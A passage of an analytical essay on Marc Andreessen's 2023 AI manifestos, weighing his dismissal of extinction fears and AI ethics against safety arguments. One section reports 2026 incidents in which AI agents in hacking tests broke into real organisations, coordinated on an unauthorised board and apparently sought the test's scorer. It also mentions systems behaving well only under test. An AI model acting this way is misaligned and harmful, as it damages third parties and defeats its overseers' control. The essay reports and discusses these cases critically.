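# Marc Andreessen's AI manifestos and their rejection of both extinction fears and AI ethics

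## The two texts and the camps they argue against

Marc Andreessen, an American software developer and investor, published two polemics about technology in 2023, "Why AI Will Save the World" (the June essay) on 6 June and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (the October manifesto) on 16 October. In both, he argues for developing artificial intelligence as fast as possible and attacks the people who want to slow or restrain it. He dismisses the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and he is just as scornful of people who worry about what AI systems already do, such as treating groups of people unequally or spreading falsehoods.

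### Andreessen and his firm

Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, at the University of Illinois in 1993, then co-founded Netscape, which sold a commercial browser. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies and profits if they grow. He has sat on the board of Facebook, now Meta, since 2008, and a16z put $400 million into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Those ties are relevant to the June essay because Andreessen claims in it to have had "a front row seat" to the fights over trust and safety, the teams and rules that online platforms use to limit abuse, fraud and harmful content.

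His firm also had money in AI when he wrote. In early 2023, a16z and other investors bought shares in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a sale that valued the company at about $29 billion, according to a New York Times account cited in Fox Business' *OpenAI valued at $80B after deal*. In March it led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, which lets people build chatbots with the personalities of real or fictional characters. The deal valued the start-up at $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Character.AI personalized chatbot service raises $150M at $1B valuation* (2023), and Bloomberg reported that an a16z partner would join the board. Fortune (2025) listed a16z among the investors in another OpenAI round in August 2025.

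In the June essay Andreessen mentions ChatGPT but not his firm's shares in its maker, though he writes near the end that he and the firm are "thrilled to back" AI engineers. Ben Thompson raised the matter later that month in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, published in his business newsletter Stratechery. Thompson explains that he has mostly avoided venture capitalists as guests because they find it hard not to "talk their book", meaning to promote what they own. Andreessen replied that his firm is a regulated adviser and that he goes out of his way not to bring up specific companies. But a general case against regulating AI companies helps all of the firm's AI holdings. That interest does not make his arguments wrong, but he tells his readers to discount people who are paid to raise alarm about AI, and a reader who accepts that test should also apply it to people who earn money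 from enthusiasm about AI.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and within months newspapers and parliaments were discussing AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of advanced AI for some two decades, responded in *Time* that six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI systems, left Google to speak freely about the risks.

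Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May and proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main rivals, signed it. Andreessen's June essay came out a week later.

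Andreessen was responding quite directly to these events. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), the passage on "true believers in killer AI" links to news coverage of Hinton's departure and the pause letter, and to Yudkowsky's article. By his own account, he wrote because of the effect on governments. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) quotes his complaint to Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had "arrived in Washington". In the same interview, Andreessen said it had also reached Brussels and other capitals, and that he felt he could not let demands for new laws continue under those conditions.

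### Two groups of critics

The people warning about AI that spring did not form one movement. AI safety is research and advocacy on preventing severe accidents, misuse and loss of control. Its gravest concern is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of the worry concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If engineers built a system far more capable than people and it pursued something else, people might no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought this argument to a wide readership.

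AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, fake intimate images, surveillance and lost work. Its practitioners tend to ask who built a system, whose data they used, and who is harmed when it fails. In a well-known 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found that the programs were wrong far more often about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. Such a result is a reason for audits and legal accountability now, whatever one thinks of superintelligence.

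The two camps were already at odds when Andreessen wrote. Within days of the pause letter, Gebru and three colleagues who had written an earlier paper with her on the dangers of large language models published a reply. They objected that the letter focused on imaginary powerful minds while companies were exploiting workers, taking data on a huge scale and concentrating power in a few hands. Hinton told CNN in May that the concerns Gebru and her colleagues had raised at Google were not as existentially serious as his own.

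The reply draws on what has become known as the distraction argument, that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harms. The argument rests on two claims. One is that public attention is scarce, so an hour of a Senate hearing spent on extinction is an hour not spent on discrimination in hiring. The other is that companies have a motive to warn of a future catastrophe, since the warning makes their products sound powerful and nobody can sue over a harm that has not happened. People in AI safety answer that one can care about both, and that the same measures, such as outside testing or a duty to disclose how a system was trained, often serve both. The pause letter is mixed evidence for the distraction argument, because it raised the loss of control over civilisation but also propaganda and the automation of jobs.

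AI ethics researchers use the distraction argument to call for stricter rules on existing systems. But someone who opposes all new rules can use the half that plays down catastrophe and leave out the rest.

### The June essay

The June essay, which is about 7,000 words long by the count of Fortune (2023), begins with a list of promises: a patient AI tutor for every child, an AI assistant for every scientist and every leader, faster growth, and new medicines. Andreessen then asks why people are afraid. He answers that every important new technology sets off a moral panic, which two kinds of people exploit. He calls them "Baptists and bootleggers", after the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 account of regulation. During American Prohibition, sincere Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. For Andreessen, the Baptists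 of AI are true believers in catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

The description fits Altman, who had asked senators for a licensing regime three weeks earlier, although Andreessen names nobody. If he meant Altman, he was attacking the policy of a company in which his own firm had just bought shares, which makes it harder to read the essay simply as salesmanship. But a venture firm invested in many small companies may well lose more from licensing than it gains through a stake in the largest.

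The essay centers on five questions, each the heading of a part. In the version a16z published, the answers are as follows.

1. *Will AI kill us all?* No, because AI is mathematics and code, without life or goals of its own.
2. *Will AI ruin our society?* No. The danger he sees lies in the people who want to police what AI may say.
3. *Will AI take all our jobs?* No, because technology raises productivity, and with it demand, employment and wages.
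4. *Will AI lead to crippling inequality?* No, because the owners of a technology earn most by selling it to everybody.
5. *Will AI lead to people doing bad things?* Yes.

Andreessen says four of the five risks are not real but accepts the fifth, that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will find AI useful. He says existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI are the right response. His third answer, on unemployment, predates the spring's alarm about AI. He had posted "Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment" on his Substack newsletter on 4 March, before the pause letter.

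He then names a sixth danger, which he calls the greatest of all, in which China achieves global dominance in AI and the United States and its allies do not. He fears this because, he writes, the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control populations. His remedy is to win the race. Fortune (2023) summed up his programme as letting businesses build the technology as quickly and aggressively as they can. Andreessen adds the condition that large companies must not use the government to shut out their competitors. The warning about China is important to the essay's argument because it implies that any delay would help a rival state.

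### The October manifesto

Four months later, in October, Andreessen published a much broader manifesto of roughly 5,200 words in 15 parts. Most of the parts are strings of one-sentence paragraphs that start with "We believe". The political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of the phrase and compared the text to a creed. In this form Andreessen mostly asserts his views, whereas in June he at least raised objections and answered them. The final part lists 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", which he offers "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations".

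*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is about technology in general. Andreessen begins by claiming that people are being lied to about technology, that growth is the source of everything good, and that technology is the only lasting source of growth. In the parts on markets, energy and abundance that follow, he calls for rich countries to multiply their energy use a thousandfold and forecasts that the world's population could easily reach 50 billion. He discusses AI mainly in one part, "Intelligence", where he calls it a "universal problem solver" and argues that any slowing of its development will cause deaths. Later parts praise strength and adventure, and one adapts a line by the Italian Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, replacing poetry with technology. Near the end, "The Enemy" lists ideas and institutions that he holds responsible for six decades of demoralisation.

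Andreessen insists that techno-optimism is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and that techno-optimists are not utopians. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) rejects both claims. Meyer is clearly right about the first, because Andreessen takes sides on political questions when he condemns universal basic income, socialism and the rules that held back nuclear power. The second is harder to judge, because Andreessen says that change happens at the margin but also wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity".

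His firm, a16z, still promotes both texts. It was featuring the June essay on its AI page in 2026, and on 1 January of that year Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reissued a podcast episode in which they discuss the manifesto.

### Effective accelerationism

In the October manifesto Andreessen says he believes in "accelerationism", which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. The word has a longer history, and its best-known theorist is the British philosopher Nick Land, another of the manifesto's patron saints. By 2023, though, most people in Silicon Valley would have taken it as a reference to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology and AI developed as fast as possible. The earliest known trace of the movement is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous Twitter users, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle.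 In December 2023 *Forbes* identified the first of them as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and whose members have made preventing AI catastrophe one of their main causes. Followers of e/acc consider that risk negligible, and they trust competition between many AI systems more than regulators.

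Andreessen made his sympathy for e/acc public in 2023 by adding the label to his social media profile, and the first two names on his list of patron saints are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. He does not share all of the founders' views. Verdon has spoken of spreading life and intelligence through the universe as an end in itself, and critics have found him too relaxed about the prospect that machines might replace humans. Andreessen, by contrast, writes that "all the machines work for us". He does share e/acc's practical programme and its habit of treating everyone who wants to go slower as one opponent.

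### A puzzle about present harms

Andreessen's rejection of both camps is odd, because he wanted to talk lawmakers out of their fear of extinction and could have argued that it distracts from present harms. He could have told them to forget the science fiction and look at biased hiring programs and faked videos, and he could have cited Gebru and her colleagues, who had already made a similar argument. He does complain of misdirected attention, writing that a moral panic makes serious concerns harder to confront and that the effort going into a ban on AI would do more good in defence against criminals and terrorists. But he does not extend this complaint to bias or misinformation, and he gives the people who study them no credit.

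In June Andreessen put the "AI ethicist" next to the "AI safety expert" among those who are "paid to be doomers". He made a similar charge that universities and grant-givers pay people to stoke panic, and linked it to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for the study of existential risk that Bostrom directed, and to a Stanford University report on AI's progress and risks. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated a printout of the essay, objected that the Stanford researchers had found many benefits along with some causes for concern, and that it was a lie to call this being paid to attack AI. In October Andreessen's manifesto listed "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" in the same sentence as "existential risk". If he had wanted to move attention from catastrophe to present harms, he would probably have spared the people who work on those harms.

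## Why Andreessen says AI will not kill us

In the June essay, Andreessen spends about a thousand words on the fear that AI will kill everybody and gives three reasons for dismissing it. He says that the fear mistakes a machine for a living thing, that no test could refute it, and that the people who voice it are either self-interested or members of a cult. If AI really were the wrong kind of thing to have goals, people could stop worrying about hostile machines. The other two reasons would not show that the fear is wrong, since an untestable claim can be true, and so can a claim made by people with bad motives.

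### The moral panic

Andreessen starts from the claim that every important technology sets off a moral panic, which he calls a "social contagion." He cites the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old alarms about new inventions, as evidence. To show that people have panicked about AI before, he links to the site's piece on Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who warned about intelligent machines in the mid-twentieth century.

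Andreessen implies that because people have usually been wrong to panic about technology, they are probably wrong now. He weakens this argument by adding that many technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern. Jacobs, in his notes on Andreessen's text, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, why those people are missing from the archive. In 1925, for example, the physician Alice Hamilton correctly warned that lead in petrol would poison the public, and governments took about half a century to act on it. Because the archive collects only failed warnings, it can't show how often warnings fail.

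Andreessen has faced this kind of dismissal himself. In the Stratechery interview, he compares the alarm about AI to witch burnings and to the public reaction to COVID-19. He also recalls that at the start of the pandemic, news outlets treated his firm's "no handshakes" sign as a slur on Asians. His critics judged his motives and overlooked the danger of the virus. He now thinks that handshakes hardly mattered, because the virus spreads through the air, but he was right to be worried.

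### Mathematics and code

His main argument is that the fear of killer AI is a "category error", which is the mistake of crediting a thing with a property that things of its kind cannot have, as if someone asked what Tuesday weighs. He does not number his steps, but they seem to be these:

1. AI is mathematics and code, which people build, own, use and control.
2. Only living things, which evolved by fighting for survival, have motives of their own.
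3. A thing without motives cannot decide to kill anybody.
4. Therefore AI will not decide to kill humanity.

He ends by saying that AI will not come alive any more than a toaster will. With Thompson, he put more weight on evolution. He said natural selection works through conflict, so people are "wired for combat", whereas an AI system is a tool and has only what engineers design into it. He has held to this view. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, a podcast, he explained why he thinks even artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work, would not become autonomous. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, a podcast episode on accelerationist philosophy (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he still says AI is best understood as code.

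By using the word "control" in the first step, Andreessen assumes that people will keep control of very capable systems. AI safety researchers dispute exactly that, so he cannot assume it in order to refute them. Owning a system doesn't guarantee control of it either. The rest of the step is true but proves little. AI is mathematics in much the way that a human being is chemistry, and nobody can predict what either will do from its ingredients alone.

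The second and third steps depend on what "wanting" means. A chess program feels no desire to win, but it will still take an opponent's queen, and if the opponent blocks one line of attack it will find another. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the practical way to predict such a program is to treat it as if it wanted to win. In ordinary speech, "wanting" can mean either having a desire or behaving as if pursuing a goal. A system does the second if it picks actions that bring the same result closer in many different circumstances, and it needn't be alive or conscious to do so.

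AI safety researchers need only this behavioural sense of "motive". If Andreessen means felt desire, his second step may well be true, but his third fails, because a system that feels nothing can still pursue a result that gets people killed. If he means goal-directed behaviour, his third step is more plausible, but his second is false, as the chess program shows. His argument works only if "motive" means felt desire in the second step and goal-directed behaviour in the third.

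The point about evolution fails for a similar reason. Bostrom, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro before him, argued that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from changing the goal. For example, a machine told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off. This argument doesn't assume that machines would inherit an animal's aggression. It is also misleading to say that an AI system has only what people design into it. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a language model until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test it to find out what it does. A system can therefore learn whatever earned a good score, even where its makers intended something else.

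Thompson raised Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. It illustrates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Andreessen replied that the story contradicts itself, because a machine clever enough to escape all human control would not be so stupid as to care only about paperclips. This reply is hard to reconcile with his category error argument. If AI has no goals, there is no reason to expect a clever one to have sensible goals. Thompson noticed something like this and asked whether Andreessen had his own orthogonality thesis, in which a machine is superhumanly intelligent but has no will. Andreessen answered that the doomers' theory requires a machine that behaves unlike any normal person or thing. This answer again uses humans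 as the model for a machine that he says is nothing like them.

The one piece of evidence he offered against orthogonality was that chatbots, he said, are already good at moral reasoning, so it is wrong to imagine a future system that schemes without being able to think about right and wrong. But a person can do perfectly on an ethics exam and still embezzle. Similarly, a chatbot's answers about moral dilemmas show what it can say when asked, but they are only weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

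Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who had interviewed Andreessen earlier in 2023, replied to the June essay with an objection that does not depend on machines having goals. He wrote that the engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down, and that the biologists of the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want to release a pandemic. The second example is weaker because nobody has established that the virus came from their laboratory, but Chernobyl is enough to show that a machine without wishes can cause a disaster its builders did not want. Andreessen concludes that AI will not *decide* to kill humanity, while the question in his heading is whether AI will kill us all. Even a sound argument for his conclusion would not rule out an accident.

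Patel also objected to Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster, because AI might become more powerful than any human being. A defender could answer that Andreessen promises only that AI will augment human intelligence and never predicts a superhuman machine, and that it makes no sense to write laws for machines nobody has built. But Andreessen expects AI to help cure all diseases and achieve interstellar travel, and he writes later in the essay that it will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world". If he is right, a fault in that layer would be dangerous even if the AI had no goals of its own.

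Jacobs found the same inconsistency in the essay's tone. In his list of benefits, Andreessen says that every child will have a tutor that is "infinitely compassionate" and offers a machine version of infinite love. A few pages later, he says that AI is only code and doesn't want anything. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. One can defend Andreessen by reading compassion as a description of behaviour, so that the tutor acts patiently and kindly without feeling anything. That reading is reasonable, but it also lets someone who fears AI say that a system could act ruthlessly without feeling anything. Jacobs writes in the same notes that he sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills us all, and objects only that Andreessen has given no rational reason for thinking so.

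### What AI agents did in 2026

When Andreessen wrote, chatbots mostly answered questions, so the dispute over machine goals was largely theoretical. By 2026 companies were running agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to work through long tasks by themselves. Some of those agents had acted well outside their instructions.

In the most serious known case, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems in July 2026 when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company on whose platform developers share AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, investigated separately. Its *Brief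 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly after information on how the test's scorer worked.

At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the tests had been set up wrongly and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then studied similar behaviour in a simulation,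 using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of the protections against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

These findings weaken Andreessen's argument that it is a category error to fear AI will decide to kill us. The agents were mathematics and code, and OpenAI owned them, but for some days it did not control them or know what they had done. Hundreds of them worked towards a result by means their developers had not approved, and the effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not any of them "wanted" anything.

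The 2026 cases are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents in the July attack showed no hostility to people. According to METR, the test itself motivated them, as it might motivate a student to break into a teacher's office to see the marking scheme. All three cases also come from hacking tests, in which the agents were supposed to attack computers but attacked the wrong ones. Human error in the set-up contributed to Anthropic's case. The British result comes from a model without its normal protections, and a comparison of two models is not much of a trend, although it is a little worrying that the more capable one overstepped more often. People found the agents and stopped them. Someone who shares Andreessen's outlook could fairly call this the ordinary history of a new technology, in which engineers discover a fault and fix it. The extinction argument also requires that a later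 system could do something like this and that nobody could stop it, which these cases cannot establish.

### A fear that no test could refute

Andreessen next argues that the fear is not scientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were "getting into a danger zone". The usual reply, he writes, is that he cannot prove AI won't kill us. He told Thompson that he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found thought experiments reaching billions of years ahead, but no engineering, no hypotheses and not even a metric. He said speculation is fun but a poor basis for real-world decisions.

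Other optimists have repeated this complaint. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The company objects that the book consists of parables and analogies, that one of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI named Sable, and that Yudkowsky and Soares never state their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could falsify. This is a fair criticism of how the book is written, since readers can't check a parable by measuring anything.

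But it doesn't follow that the fear itself is untestable, because the claim that AI will cause human extinction is really several claims, and some of them are open to measurement:

1. AI systems will become able to carry out long and complicated plans without human help.
2. Some of them will act against their developers' intentions.
3. The developers will fail to notice this, or to correct it, in time.
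4. A system that has escaped correction will be able to kill everybody or take permanent control, and will do it.

Researchers were testing the first of these before Andreessen asked his questions. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 said that outside evaluators had tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. They found that it could not do so effectively, which was a clear and reassuring result. The evaluators later became METR, which now also measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at least 16 hours, and warned that METR's present tasks cannot measure reliably beyond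 that point. If the figure had stayed at a few minutes, that would have counted heavily against the extinction argument.

Developers also now have a partial answer to the question about the danger zone. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months after the June essay, and OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December. These documents name dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping to make biological weapons, breaking into well-defended computer systems or automating AI research, and set thresholds at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in hacking ability in February 2026, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 1 September it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the next level up, according to *Path to Astra*. The companies write these thresholds themselves and can change them,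 so crossing one may not oblige a company to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

The second and third claims in the list are harder to measure, but the 2026 incidents are relevant to both. Agents did act outside their instructions, and OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to connect it with its own test. Developers could still get better at catching such behaviour than they were that July, and several years of better detection would be a reason to worry less.

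The fourth claim cannot be tested directly, and nobody would be left to learn from a positive result. Tests on present systems may also be a poor guide to systems far more capable than people, particularly if such a system can tell a test from real use and behaves well only in the test. The claim itself sets no date, so each year that humanity survives refutes only the people who predicted extinction for that year. Nor could any single outcome show that a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of extinction was wrong. Andreessen is right about this part of the argument, and people in AI safety should say so more often.

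Governments do make decisions about questions they cannot test, though. Nobody has tested whether a full nuclear war would end civilisation, so officials reason about it from measured explosions, known stockpiles and models of the atmosphere. The evidence that AI could cause human extinction is much thinner, but requiring a complete test before taking precautions would also have ruled out planning for nuclear war.

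Andreessen's own position is not falsifiable either, because calling the fear a category error implies that no evidence could ever support it. When Thompson asked what finding would change his mind, Andreessen replied by asking whether today's systems were "seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth". He was joking, at least about the emperor, but it is the only test he gave, and in giving it he treated the risk as a question of fact rather than a confusion about categories. Three years later, agents did take control of computers belonging to someone else. That meets part of his test, so by his own standard the evidence has moved some way towards the people he was mocking.

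He then told Thompson that engineers build something, test it, find the risks and work out how to contain them. That is close to what METR and the AI Security Institute do. He seems to disagree with them less about method than about whether anything dangerous could happen before the containment is ready.

More recently, Andreessen has argued that utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because a world of eight billion people is messy, according to *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a16z's summary of a podcast from that April. This argument is better than the toaster one because people can check it year by year against how quickly businesses and governments adopt AI. Slower change would give the world more time to prepare, but it is no reason to think that the danger is imaginary.

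### Baptists, bootleggers and banks

Andreessen's remaining argument is about people, and it borrows a theory from the economist Yandle, who had worked in US federal agencies and wanted to explain why so many regulations seemed badly designed for their stated purpose. Yandle's own example in 1983 was the law that closes bars and liquor shops on Sundays, which removes the bootleggers' legal competitors for one day a week. The bootleggers cannot tell legislators what they really want, so they need the Baptists to supply a respectable reason. The Baptists in turn need the bootleggers, who have a steadier interest in keeping the law in place. Yandle thought that lasting regulation often has both kinds of support, and that its details tend to suit the people who make money from it.

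The theory of Baptists and bootleggers is useful, and Andreessen applies it sensibly in his suspicion of licences for AI companies. He accepts that the Baptists of AI are sincere reformers, but complains that the bootleggers "win" and the reformers are left wondering what went wrong.

Andreessen offers the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, as proof. In his account, the reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks took over the law and are now much larger. The largest American banks have grown a great deal, and the Senate did vote down an amendment to limit their size, but the growth is poor evidence that the banks captured the law. Some of it came from takeovers during the crisis, before Dodd-Frank existed, such as JPMorgan's purchase of Washington Mutual in 2008. The big banks also lobbied hard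 against major parts of the law, which placed heavier duties on them than on small banks, including yearly tests of whether they could survive a severe recession. Small banks did complain, with some reason, that compliance costs hurt them most, and in 2018 Congress loosened the rules for many of them. The lesson may be that legislators should write rules with small firms in mind, not that they should write no rules.

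Yandle's theory also applies to opposition to regulation. An investor who gains from light rules has a stronger public case when people with nobler motives are on his side. Open-source programmers who care about freedom to tinker, free-speech campaigners and e/acc believers can all play the Baptist. A similar coalition backed the repeal of Prohibition. Many people opposed the ban on principle, while some rich supporters of repeal, including Pierre du Pont, hoped that alcohol taxes would replace their income taxes. On this reading, Andreessen is a bootlegger for light regulation, and his firm has since spent heavily on AI politics. He may well be a Baptist too, since there is no reason to doubt that he believes what he writes.

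If Andreessen's financial stake in AI does not refute his argument, then OpenAI's wish for a licence does not refute Altman's. The theory still gives voters a reason to ask who would make money from the details of any proposed rule, or of any proposal to have no rule.

### Doomers, cults and ethicists

Andreessen says he would not normally question people's motives, but is doing so here because the AI catastrophists are so extreme. Jacobs remarks that Andreessen had already called the bootleggers venal and manipulative a few pages earlier. Nearly half of the part on extinction is about motives.

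Andreessen starts with the scientists and executives who build AI and say that it frightens them. He quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Andreessen's point is that people who say their invention may end the world are boasting about it, and he advises readers to watch what they do and ignore what they say. It is a good question why anyone would build a machine they think might kill everyone. The usual answer, that a less careful rival would build it otherwise, is convenient for the people who give it. But Oppenheimer is an odd example, because the bomb was as dangerous as he said, whatever he gained by saying so.

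Andreessen then says that the fear of AI has become a cult. He offers some evidence. He links to a former insider's unhappy account of life around two Bay Area organisations in the AI safety world, and he mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who funded the cause until his business collapsed in 2022. He also copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, and inserts AI in square brackets. The definition fits loosely, because "AI bans" have to serve as both the dramatic event that believers call for and the purified world that follows. It would also fit a movement that expects machines to bring about a new age of plenty, and Andreessen himself writes that if AI replaced all human labour the result would be a "material utopia".

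It is also hard to see what evidence could count against Andreessen's diagnosis of a cult. When an eminent researcher such as Hinton comes to share the fear, Andreessen says that the cult has "pulled in" some actual industry experts. He can therefore count experts against the cult when they disagree with it, but take their agreement as a sign that it is spreading. He had just made the same complaint about his opponents, that no evidence could refute their theory.

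Andreessen supports his charge of extremism with Yudkowsky's article about bombing data centres. Jacobs replies that Yudkowsky is about as extreme as a critic of AI can get, and that Andreessen presents this one man's view as the position of all critics. Andreessen also conflates two kinds of violence. Yudkowsky's proposal is frightening, but it would have governments use the force, whereas the Manson Family and the Peoples Temple, which Andreessen also mentions, were groups whose members committed murder.

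In the sentence that matters most for AI ethics, Andreessen groups ethicists with safety experts as people paid to be doomers. It comes between his descriptions of the boasters and the cultists. Ethicists do not belong in a passage about extinction. Gebru and her colleagues thought talk of extinction was a distraction, so it is strange to accuse their field of being paid to spread it.

His other two arguments don't apply to the ethicists. The category error is irrelevant to them, because a biased face-analysis program can do harm without wanting anything. The demand for a testable hypothesis fails too, since Buolamwini and Gebru tested one and published the error rates. Motive is the only argument in this part of the essay that covers both camps, and it does so because it doesn't address what either of them says. It also fits some of the best-known people badly, since neither Gebru nor Hinton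 chose the better-paid side. Gebru lost her position at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. She says the company fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Hinton also gave up a job at Google.

Investors with similar financial interests can still disagree about AI. Point Nine, a venture capital firm that also invests in AI start-ups, has much the same interest as a16z in public enthusiasm for AI, but its *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* rebuts the June essay. It argues that Andreessen psychoanalyses worried people instead of answering them, and it nominates his sentence about AI having no goals for a prize in packing the most questionable assumptions into a short space.

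Just before the part on extinction, in the text a16z published, Andreessen writes that it "isn't sufficient" to identify the actors and impugn their motives, and that the arguments of both groups should be considered on their merits. He also grants that Baptists are sometimes right. He is correct on these points, and they undermine most of what he goes on to say about cults and salaries. A person's interests matter when others have to take his word for something, as when an executive describes a model that no outsider has examined. Readers should discount such testimony, whether it is alarming or reassuring. They have much less reason to discount a claim they can check themselves. In 2019 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test of face-analysis programs and found that the companies named in the original study had cut their error rates. Anyone who suspected the researchers of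 being paid to find fault could have run the same test.

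## How bias and misinformation work is recast as censorship

In the next part of the June essay, Andreessen considers whether AI will ruin our society, a subject that AI ethicists do work on. He summarizes their worry as the idea that if the murder robots don't get us, "the hate speech and misinformation will". He then turns to the people who raise the worry, without examining how much hate speech or misinformation AI systems produce or whom it hurts.

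People who worry about harmful outputs call their project "AI alignment". Somebody has to choose the values a system is aligned with, and Andreessen asks whose values those will be. He argues from the example of social media that rules against even the worst content always grow into wider censorship. He thinks the same process would do much more damage in AI, which will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he urges readers not to let "the thought police" suppress it.

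In the text that a16z published, Andreessen writes that the old concerns about "hate speech" and "misinformation" are moving from social media to AI. He mentions bias in this argument only in a parenthesis, where he calls algorithmic bias the "mathematical counterpart" of hate speech. He gives no reason for the comparison, but without it his case against speech rules wouldn't apply to people who study how software treats job applicants or patients.

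He also gives no example of an AI system that censors too much, as Gordon (2023) pointed out in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* the day after the essay appeared. He could have cited ChatGPT, since users showed early in 2023 that it would write a poem praising Joe Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump.

### Where the word "alignment" came from

Andreessen says that the field recently switched from "AI safety", the term used by people who fear that AI will kill us, to "AI alignment", the term used by people worried about societal harms. He adds that the original safety people resent the change and now want to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

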